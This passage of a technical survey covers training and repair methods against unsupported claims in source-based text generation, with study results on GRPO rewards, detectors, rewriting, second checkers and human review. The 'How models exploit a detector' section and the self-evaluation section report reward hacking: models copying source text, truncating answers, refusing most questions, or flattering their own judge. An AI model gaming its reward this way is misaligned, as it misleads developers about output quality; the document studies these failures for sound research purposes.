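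| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Training on the faithful answers alone produced almost no improvement, so the gain depended on the rejected answers. The four trained models also improved on altered passages from another question collection, where they gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time. They still struggled with questions that had several altered facts, scoring between 47% and 55%.

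Bi and colleagues also checked whether the models had become less truthful when given no source. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, accuracy changed by at most about two points.

The experiment has limited relevance to one-line sources. Every passage contained an answer, and the training taught the model to prefer that answer to a remembered one. In the GDELT Project's test, Bison-32K's additions didn't contradict the transcript, so there was no conflict for this training to resolve. An operator could build more suitable pairs from real short sources, each matching a summary that includes only the source's facts with one that adds an unsupported detail, such as a mention of Mar-a-Lago. Bi and colleagues didn't test such pairs.

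### Reinforcement learning with a reward for support

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and a program scores them. The training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. If answer *i* earns reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, and the group has mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, its advantage is

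*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*) / *s*.

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Roit and colleagues used an older algorithm, but their reward shows the basic design. It combines the log probability that the article entails the summary with a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, which keeps the model from losing its ability to summarize. They tried the penalty at two strengths, with different sampling temperatures.

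| Training | Accepted by the entailment model | Supported, according to people | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Deletion of unsupported examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

The weak penalty doubled the share of summaries that people judged to be supported by the source. The same entailment model helped far more when used for reinforcement learning than for deletion, perhaps because reinforcement learning corrected the summarization model's own mistakes, while deletion could only remove other writers' mistakes from the examples.

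### Why rewarding only the final answer can backfire

Many developers reward a reasoning model only for reaching the right answer, because software can check that easily. But a model can reach the right answer through a step that the source doesn't support, and the reward then reinforces that step too.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) gives an example in which a model must name the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. The model connects the team to Stockholm by recalling that Bromma is a district of the city, which none of the passages mentions, and correctly answers Stockholm Arlanda. In the paper's test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. The set consists of traces on which judge models disagreed, so the share in ordinary output may differ.

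The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. They rewarded one version only for the format and final answer, and the other also for the share of its steps that a small detector found supported. The table gives the average faithfulness of the steps, as scored by Qwen3.5-27B, and the score for answers to questions that require facts from several passages. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Faithfulness: original | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards | Answers: original | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
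|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| 4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 53.2 | 60.2 | 63.5 |

When only its answers were rewarded, the 1.7B model's answer score more than doubled, but its reasoning became less faithful. Rewarding the reasoning steps reversed that decline and also slightly improved the answers. The 4B model's reasoning did not become less faithful under the answer reward, so the decline doesn't always occur.

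Scores from a second model, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern. However, Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the three judges whose labels trained the step detector, and another was from the Gemma 4 family. Some of the gain could therefore come from the trained models learning what these judges accept. Human labels on the trained models' reasoning would show how much.

### Two methods named FaithRL

Two unrelated groups published methods called FaithRL in 2026. The one in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* targets very small reasoning models. Vectara's detector, HHEM, checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against the source. If a sentence fails, the software cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and has the model write a new continuation. Training can then compare two continuations that share a supported beginning.

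The method also scores each reasoning sentence directly. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If the answer is right, supported sentences start at +1 and unsupported ones get −1. This let the model earn points by padding its reasoning with supported but useless sentences, so the researchers deducted points from sentences that closely resembled earlier ones or repeated the same phrases.

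The next table gives averages over five question collections. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers that a judge model rated faithful, and the second is an accuracy score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | Answer reward only | FaithRL with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% / 44.9 | 77.3% / 38.7 | 79.8% / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% / 60.2 | 80.0% / 63.7 | 83.5% / 65.1 |
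| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% / 69.3 | 81.8% / 69.9 | 91.5% / 73.7 |

The answer reward lowered Qwen3-1.7B's faithfulness by eight points and hardly improved its accuracy. The same reward made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less faithful. Most of the method's benefit comes from resampling. Without it, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, barely higher than before training.

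An unsupported step can do harm even when the answer is right. The researchers took such cases from a collection of news questions and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported steps. The original DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them and Qwen3-1.7B to 49%. These rates are high partly because, out of every five new questions, the researchers kept only the one that caused the most errors.

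*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the balance between guessing and refusing. Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, while rewarding only the avoidance of errors encourages it to refuse everything. *FaithRL* bases its rewards on how well the model did before training. If the model answered a share *x*<sub>0</sub> of questions correctly and *y*<sub>0</sub> wrongly, a correct answer or justified refusal scores *y*<sub>0</sub>, an unnecessary refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*x*<sub>0</sub>.

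On the MuSiQue questions, Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong. If a question has an answer in the source and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering pays better than refusing when

0.328*p* − 0.541(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must exceed about 62%. A model that is already accurate faces a higher threshold.

The method also checks whether each reasoning step is supported by the passages that human annotators marked as evidence. It rewards only the supported steps when an answer scores above the group's average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps when an answer scores below it. The table gives averages over three question collections that include unanswerable questions.

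| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.3% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer reward only | 80.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FaithRL with adaptive reward | 84.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer reward only | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FaithRL with adaptive reward | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The answer reward reduced errors here because the training data included questions whose correct answer was "I don't know". But it did not meaningfully improve the share of reasoning steps that were supported. The method by Gui and colleagues raised that share from 51.4% to 82.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so the last column doesn't directly measure support. The method also needs annotated evidence for every training question, which most operators don't have.

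*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a stricter way to combine the two goals for a medical system that searches for its own evidence. The model earns the reward for a correct answer only if it also meets a faithfulness condition. The reward penalizes retrieving nothing, which would let the model avoid the condition, and retrieving a great deal, which would make the condition too easy to meet.

### Rewarding a model's own judgment of support

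A step detector needs labeled training data, and checking answers requires knowing the right ones. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, instead asked the model being trained to assess its own answers and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward.

The first test of this method was on school mathematics, using the question "Is the answer correct?" and no labeled answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a version trained with the right answers.

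To train for faithfulness, the researchers asked the model whether the context supported its answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed factually correct. This run still needed labels, because they added the self-assessment to an ordinary reward for matching the known answer. The model trained on 1,600 reading questions and then answered questions from FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge. Its accuracy was 28.2% before training, 61.8% with the answer reward alone and 70.4% with both rewards. With 300 test questions, the gain from adding the self-assessment is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

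However, average accuracy on new questions from the collections used in training was lower with both rewards (57.0%) than with the answer reward alone (62.1%). Most of the difference came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the mathematics training without labels, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write answers that it would rate highly as judge, for example by declaring that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the questions largely did. Nobody tested this approach for faithfulness, but it might also help to have people label whether the source supports the output for a small share of the training outputs.

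### How models exploit a detector

A detector only approximates what the developers want. If the model finds an easier way to score well on the detector than writing better sentences, training will reinforce it, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can do this by copying from the source. In RAGTruth, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote in their own words were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences.

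Suppose the reward is the share of supported sentences. If *q* is the share of copied sentences, *s*<sub>c</sub> the share of copied sentences with support, and *s*<sub>o</sub> the same share for sentences in the model's own words, then

*R* = *s*<sub>o</sub> + *q*(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>o</sub>).

With the RAGTruth figures, a model that copies 40% of its sentences has a reward of 91.9%. If it copies 80%, the reward rises to 96.0%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

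The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions that require long answers based on five passages. The columns show the reward, the share of words copied from the passages, answer length, the share of empty sentences, the refusal rate and how often the answer contained the expected facts. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

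| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Empty | Refused | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

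Every version earned a higher reward than the original model but gave fewer of the expected facts. Plain GRPO produced 14-word answers that were mostly copied. Adding a penalty for copying stopped this, but the model then refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. Training with DPO on pairs ranked by the detector also increased copying. The increase was smaller, but still present, when the two answers in each pair contained similar amounts of copied text.

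Pham, Vu and colleagues reward individual sentences during training. A sentence is rewarded only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Each sentence is compared with all the others written for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from the good sentences around it. Across four models and five question collections, the method reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported self-written sentences. Two judge models rated the answers about as good as the original model's.

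This reward suits explanations and long answers, but it is a poor fit for a system that works from one-line sources. The best output there may be nearly identical to the source, and a near-copy of the Biden sentence, for example, would receive no reward.

A model can also learn to make the errors its detector misses. Results from Roit and colleagues give a rough estimate of this effect. Before reinforcement learning, people rejected 72.7% of the summaries and the entailment model rejected 36.1%, so it caught at most half of the bad ones. After training with the weak penalty, people rejected fewer summaries, 43.4%, but the entailment model rejected only 5.3%, so it caught at most about an eighth of the bad ones.

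A reward from a judge model would likely miss true additions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that judge models tend to accept a correct detail that the source lacks. Training on that reward could teach a model to add correct details such as "Mar-a-Lago" and to avoid only the additions that the judge can identify as false.

### What to measure alongside faithfulness

Each way of exploiting the reward leaves a trace in some other measurement, so a test of a trained model needs several.

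| Possible problem | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| More copying | Share of copied words, and the error rate among sentences in the model's own words |
| Less content | Number of supported claims, and share of the source's main facts included |
| Empty sentences | Share of sentences that the question alone supports |
| Too many refusals | Refusal rates on answerable and unanswerable questions, counted separately |
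| Errors the detector misses | Human labels, and a detector that played no part in training |
| Unsupported reasoning | Share of unsupported steps, including in cases with a correct answer |
| Loss of other abilities | Accuracy on the original task, and on questions without a source |

A shorter output isn't always worse. In the study by Roit and colleagues, reinforcement learning with the weak penalty shortened the average summary by four words, but the share of summaries that people judged to contain the important information rose from 61.6% to 78.0%. When the source is only one sentence, training should often make the model write less. Counting the source's facts that appear in the output is therefore a better test than counting words.

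### From small models to the strongest ones

The results from 2024 and 2026 come from models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. TeleAI, an institute of the Chinese operator China Telecom, contributed to *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to the paper by Gui and colleagues. Both laboratories are large, but the main training results in these papers also come from small open models. The TeleAI team cautions that larger models may differ in how they hallucinate, exploit rewards and respond to step rewards.

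The evidence on how model size affects the gains from training is mixed. In *GRACE*, training with step rewards raised faithfulness by 6.9 points for the 1.7B model but only 0.8 for the 8B model. If that trend continued, the strongest models would gain very little. But when Roit and colleagues trained T5 with reinforcement learning, the entailment model's acceptance rate rose by about 27 points for the Base version and about 31 points for the much larger XXL version.

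Stronger models may also need more training to stay within the source. In the test by Bi and colleagues, GPT-4o followed a passage with one altered fact only 12.1% of the time, far less often than Llama 2 7B. The researchers suggest that more advanced models rely more on their own knowledge, but they compared too few models to establish this.

As a model hallucinates less, the detector used to train it needs to be more accurate. Once only 5% of a model's outputs are unsupported, a detector with FaithJudge's error rates on *FaithBench* would raise mostly false alarms, so most of the penalties in training would fall on supported text.

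## Correcting or withholding unsupported claims

Even a well-trained model will write some claims that its source doesn't support. A detector will flag many of these, along with some supported claims, and the operator then has to decide what to do with each flagged claim.

| Action | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | The source has nothing on the point | Supported claims disappear after false alarms |
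| Rewrite it from the source | The source has the right detail, or supports part of the claim | The rewrite adds a new error |
| Regenerate the answer | Errors run through the whole output and vary between attempts | The same error returns, or the detector misses a new one |
| Mark it for the reader | False alarms are common and the reader can check the source | Readers ignore the marks, or trust everything unmarked |
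| Send it to a person | A mistake would be costly | Review takes time, and reviewers also make errors |

A sentence can contain both a detail that should be kept and one that should be removed. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the example of a summary which claims that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supports the prison term but not the date. Deleting the whole claim would also remove the supported prison term, while a rewrite can keep "She could face 15 years in prison."

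*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), which concerns multimodal models, includes a prompt for revising flagged claims. The model should correct a flagged claim that contradicts the source, keep one that the source directly supports, and remove one that it can't verify or replace. It may not add new facts or change unflagged claims, except for small edits that keep the text coherent.

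When a model regenerates its answer until a detector accepts it, the detector's errors limit the quality of the result. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that, with repeated attempts, the share of good final answers approaches the share of good answers among those the detector would accept. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are free of unsupported claims, and the detector passes 90% of these and 15% of the faulty ones. Then 72% of the accepted drafts are clean, no matter how many attempts the operator allows. If only 5% of the model's drafts are clean, 24% of the accepted ones are.

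In the GDELT test, Bison-32K put Trump's announcement at Mar-a-Lago in all four runs that had a transcript, so repeating the request would probably have failed too. In such cases the operator should change the request before trying again, for example by asking only for a title.

### An example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a set of outputs contains 1,000 claims, 80 of them unsupported. A detector catches 85% of the unsupported claims (68) and wrongly flags 10% of the 920 supported ones (92). Deleting every flagged claim lowers the hallucination rate from 8% to about 1.4% (12 of the remaining 840 claims), but it removes more supported claims than unsupported ones.

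Real detectors can be less precise. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the verdicts of a judge model, Qwen-2.5-32B, with human labels on 6,921 claims from RAGTruth responses. The judge caught 86% of the 1,206 unsupported claims, almost the same share as in the example, but wrongly flagged 27% of the supported ones. Deleting every flagged claim would have cut the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9%, but would also have removed 1,549 supported claims.

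The example also assumes that the detector catches 85% of every kind of error. As Peisakhovsky and colleagues found, judge models often miss true additions, probably because they have learned the same facts as the writer model. Suppose 40 of the 80 unsupported claims are additions of this kind, such as "Mar-a-Lago", and the detector catches only 30% of them. It then catches 46 unsupported claims, and deleting every flagged claim leaves 34 unsupported claims among 862, or 3.9%. The next table shows how the result worsens as the overall share caught falls, with false alarms held at 10%.

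| Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims left | Rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 12 of 840 | 1.4% |
| 60% | 32 of 860 | 3.7% |
| 30% | 56 of 884 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 72 of 900 | 8.0% |

In the last row, the detector flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, so deletion shortens the text without making it more faithful. Measuring the result with the same detector would hide this, because every claim it flagged is gone and it would count zero unsupported claims in all four rows. The check after deletion needs human labels or a different detector.

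### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared three ways to repair 916 RAGTruth responses that a detector had flagged. The judge model labeled 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in these responses unsupported. The first method deleted all the unsupported claims. The second replaced them with source text where possible. In the third, a smaller model first tried to rewrite each claim.

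Software rejected any rewrite that contained a name, number or date missing from the source, or that still failed the support check. It used source text instead, and if that also failed, it deleted the claim. Three judge models then labeled the finished responses. The last three columns give the share each judge labeled as hallucinated.

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
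|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, although for Llama the difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. Their hallucination rates are much too high. Before any repair, the judges labeled as hallucinated 74% to 98% of the responses that human annotators had marked clean.

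The repair pipeline also edited 83.5% of the clean responses, and the deletion version removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited. The amount of text kept doesn't show whether that text is still useful. In one response, the pipeline replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a supported but off-topic source sentence about its confusing menu.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, traced what happens to individual claims during rewriting. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed, in up to three rounds. The researchers repeated this with different search settings, producing 1,920 final answers. They also audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking.

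Only 284 of the flags (47%) marked a claim that contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were false alarms, and the remaining 87 marked claims based on another source or another version of the guidelines. A system restricted to the supplied guidelines would have to treat those 87 claims as unsupported too, so 61% of the flags would be correct for such a system.

Many flags concerned the same claim, so these counts include each claim only once. Of 59 errors, rewriting corrected 38 and weakened 8 into claims that were easier to defend. But of 75 claims that the checker had flagged by mistake, 15 became false when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. At these rates, rewriting would fix 53 of the 68 unsupported claims that the detector caught in the 1,000-claim example, but make 18 of the 92 wrongly flagged claims false. Including the 12 unsupported claims that the detector missed, 45 of the 1,000 claims, or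 4.5%, would be unsupported. That is about three times the rate after deletion, although rewriting removes no claims. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a reviser may replace a supported, unflagged clause while fixing the one beside it.

Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but this figure counts only claims that the checker still flagged at the end. When a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, the results implied that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. That would be about 450 claims across the 1,920 answers, with a range of about 95 to 960.

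### When the source has no right answer

Rewriting is riskiest when the source contains no replacement for the error. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a method that takes replacements only from the source. If a summary contains a name or number that the article lacks, software creates alternative versions using others of the same type from the article. A classifier then picks the best version, which may be the original.

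The method changed 13.3% of BART's summaries of BBC articles. Two experts labeled a sample of 95 changed summaries before and after the swap.

| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Most of the additions disappeared, but nearly a third of the changed summaries now misstated something from the article. One original summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which is correct but wasn't in the article. The software changed it to 39, a number the article used for something else, so the false age looked as if it came from the source.

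One-line sources offer even fewer replacements. If a summary of the Biden item mentions a meeting with Xi Jinping, the software could only replace Xi's name with Joe Biden's, so it should delete the claim instead.

Because the method left most summaries unchanged, it would raise the share of faithful summaries across all of BART's output by only about 5 percentage points.

### Revising a whole draft

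A simpler approach is to give a model the source and the finished draft and ask it to fix any errors. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) did this with plain-language versions of medical abstracts. They told Llama 3.3 70B to correct anything that didn't match the source, or to return the draft unchanged if it was accurate.

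Revision roughly doubled one system's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference text, from 7.63 to 15.00 on one test set and from 5.32 to 9.89 on another. But a second system's SARI score, which measures the quality of simplification, fell from 42.98 to 33.41. The revised texts kept more of the source's wording, so the model had partly undone the simplification. Neither score measures unsupported claims, so we can't tell from these results how many the revision removed.

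How well a correction works also depends on what the model checks the draft against. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) had GPT-4o mini correct 819 news summaries, many with deliberately altered names or relations. They used two methods, CoVe and RARR, in which the model writes questions about the draft, answers them and rewrites the draft to match the answers. An entailment model then estimated the probability that each result contradicted a correct summary. The average was 42% for CoVe and 40% for RARR when GPT-4o mini answered the questions from its own knowledge, and 18% and 19% when it used the original article.

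The corrections still lost or changed information. Giving RARR the article raised the average probability that its corrected summary entailed the right one only from 45% to 47%. CoVe, whose prompt contained no worked examples, also tended to add material. For example, when it used web search results to correct a summary about the founder of Ozy Media, it wrote that he had been arrested, then that there was no information about his arrest, and added that the company's chairman had stepped down. RARR's prompt had six examples, and its corrections stayed much closer to the draft.

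Telling the model exactly what is wrong may also help. In *FactSelfCheck* (2025), 74% of sentences were still false after a correction without hints. Pointing out the false sentences reduced this to 70%, and pointing out the false facts within them reduced it to 64%. The test measured whether sentences were true, not whether a source supported them.

Cleaning up a draft without checking it against the source does little. In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tried four simple fixes on summaries of two documents. They kept only the first five bullets, or removed bullets that were redundant, off topic or mere paraphrases of the topic. F1 changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Keeping the first five bullets helped most, by up to 2.5 points, because later bullets were more often wrong. Removing off-topic bullets lowered F1 on news by 1.5 to 2.6 points,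 perhaps because the model misidentified too many of them.

These fixes worked less well than the abstract's phrase "only moderately effective" suggests. But the experiment is a weak test of correcting hallucinations, because Belém and colleagues also count vague, repetitive and off-topic points as errors. In the news summaries they checked by hand, at most 9% of any model's errors were fabrications.

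### Self-checking and separate checkers

The simplest way to check a draft is to have the model that wrote it review it. This can fix some mistakes, but models tend to overlook errors in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with errors either as part of their own output or as someone else's. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors were presented as someone else's. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

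Pasting the draft into a new conversation may help, because the model then reads it as somebody else's text, but the benefit may be small. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that wrote the material found them with an F1 of 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

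One review by the writing model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the writing model's reviews.

A medical study gives more direct evidence about source-based text. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama-3.1-8B turn hospital notes into discharge instructions and then revise them. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading counted the hallucinations.

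| Version | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| First draft | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 31 |
| Revised with MedCat, which matches medical terms | 25 |
| Revised with a prompted detector | 22 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the kinds of error also changed. Revision without a detector reduced statements that contradicted the notes from 8 to 2, but increased unsupported medications from 1 to 6 and unsupported numbers from 0 to 3. The model seems to have fixed misreadings while adding new details.

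Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. The more alike the writer's and the checker's answers were, the less the checking helped. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written.

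To find unsupported sentences, *MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had two copies of one model, or two different models, discuss summaries of interviews and meetings until they agreed. The paper reports its results as balanced accuracy.

| Checkers | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 72.7% | 77.7% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5% | 75.5% |
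| Two copies of Claude | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3% | 80.2% |

A second copy added almost nothing, and a different model added about two points.

Models from different companies share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56.

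A correlation that high would make a second detector much less useful. In the 1,000-claim example, suppose the operator adds a second detector with the same accuracy and deletes any claim that either one flags. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.15² = 2.25% of the 80 unsupported claims, or about 2. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss

0.15² + 0.56 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 9.4%,

or between 7 and 8 claims, compared with 12 for one detector alone.

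It is less clear how to choose a checker that misses different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. A weaker checker can therefore catch errors that a second leading model would miss, though it will also make more mistakes. In the same test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven large and small models.

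### Showing readers the relevant source text

If the operator marks a claim instead of changing it, the reader has to find the relevant part of the source. Citations usually point only to supporting text, so an unsupported sentence has no citation. *Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) instead links every sentence of a summary to the source text that best helps a reader judge it.

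For unsupported sentences, 11% of the links led to a contradiction, 36% to a close match that differed in a detail, and 36% to the place where the information would have appeared had the source included it. For the remaining 17%, no part of the source was especially relevant.

Research students then judged summary sentences with and without these links. The source documents were transcripts averaging about 950 words.

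| Who made the links | Time per sentence, without and with links | Balanced accuracy, without and with links |
|---|---|---|
| People | 108 and 76 seconds | 77.9% and 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 118 and 86 seconds | 77% and 68% |

Both kinds of link saved time, but only the human-made ones came with higher accuracy. Each comparison used few sentences, so the changes in accuracy could be due to chance. The students found that Gemini's links were less focused and often covered several paragraphs. The study didn't measure how much the links on unsupported sentences alone helped people. Most automatic judges did worse when only the supported sentences had links, which is some evidence that the links on unsupported sentences help.

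A model's own highlights can give readers false confidence. In *HoT* (2025), highlighted facts helped people check answers about 15 seconds faster. With highlights, they recognized 84.5% of correct answers as correct but only 54.8% of wrong answers as wrong.

Readers may not open a source if they have to click. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on source links. Citations also don't show which parts of a summary are likely to be wrong, as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes. A better display puts the flagged claim next to the relevant source text. If the source is a single line, the display can show all of it, so nobody has to choose a passage.

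Links can also help a model correct unsupported sentences. Ernst and colleagues asked three models to fix 20 such sentences, and an expert judged the results.

| Model | Fixed with the full source | Full source, linked text highlighted | Linked text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45% | 50% | 30% |

The two small models did best with only the linked text, while Claude needed the surrounding context. People made these links, so a model's own links might help less.

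### Sending claims to a person

Human review is slow, so an operator has to choose which claims to send to a reviewer. Disagreement between checkers is a useful guide to which ones to choose. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 claims that the first checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. The doctor found 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims that both checkers had accepted.

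Reviewing the 160 flagged claims in the 1,000-claim example would take about 3.4 hours at 76 seconds each, compared with 21 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewer is right 82% of the time, as the students were with human-made links, they would restore about 75 of the 92 supported claims that deletion would have removed. They would also wrongly restore about 12 of the 68 flagged claims that are unsupported. Together with the 12 that the detector missed, about 24 unsupported claims would be left among the 928 that remain, or 2.6%.

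Deleting every flagged claim gives a lower rate, 1.4%, but loses far more supported content. If an unsupported claim does more harm than a missing one, the reviewer should restore a flagged claim only after finding words in the source that support it.
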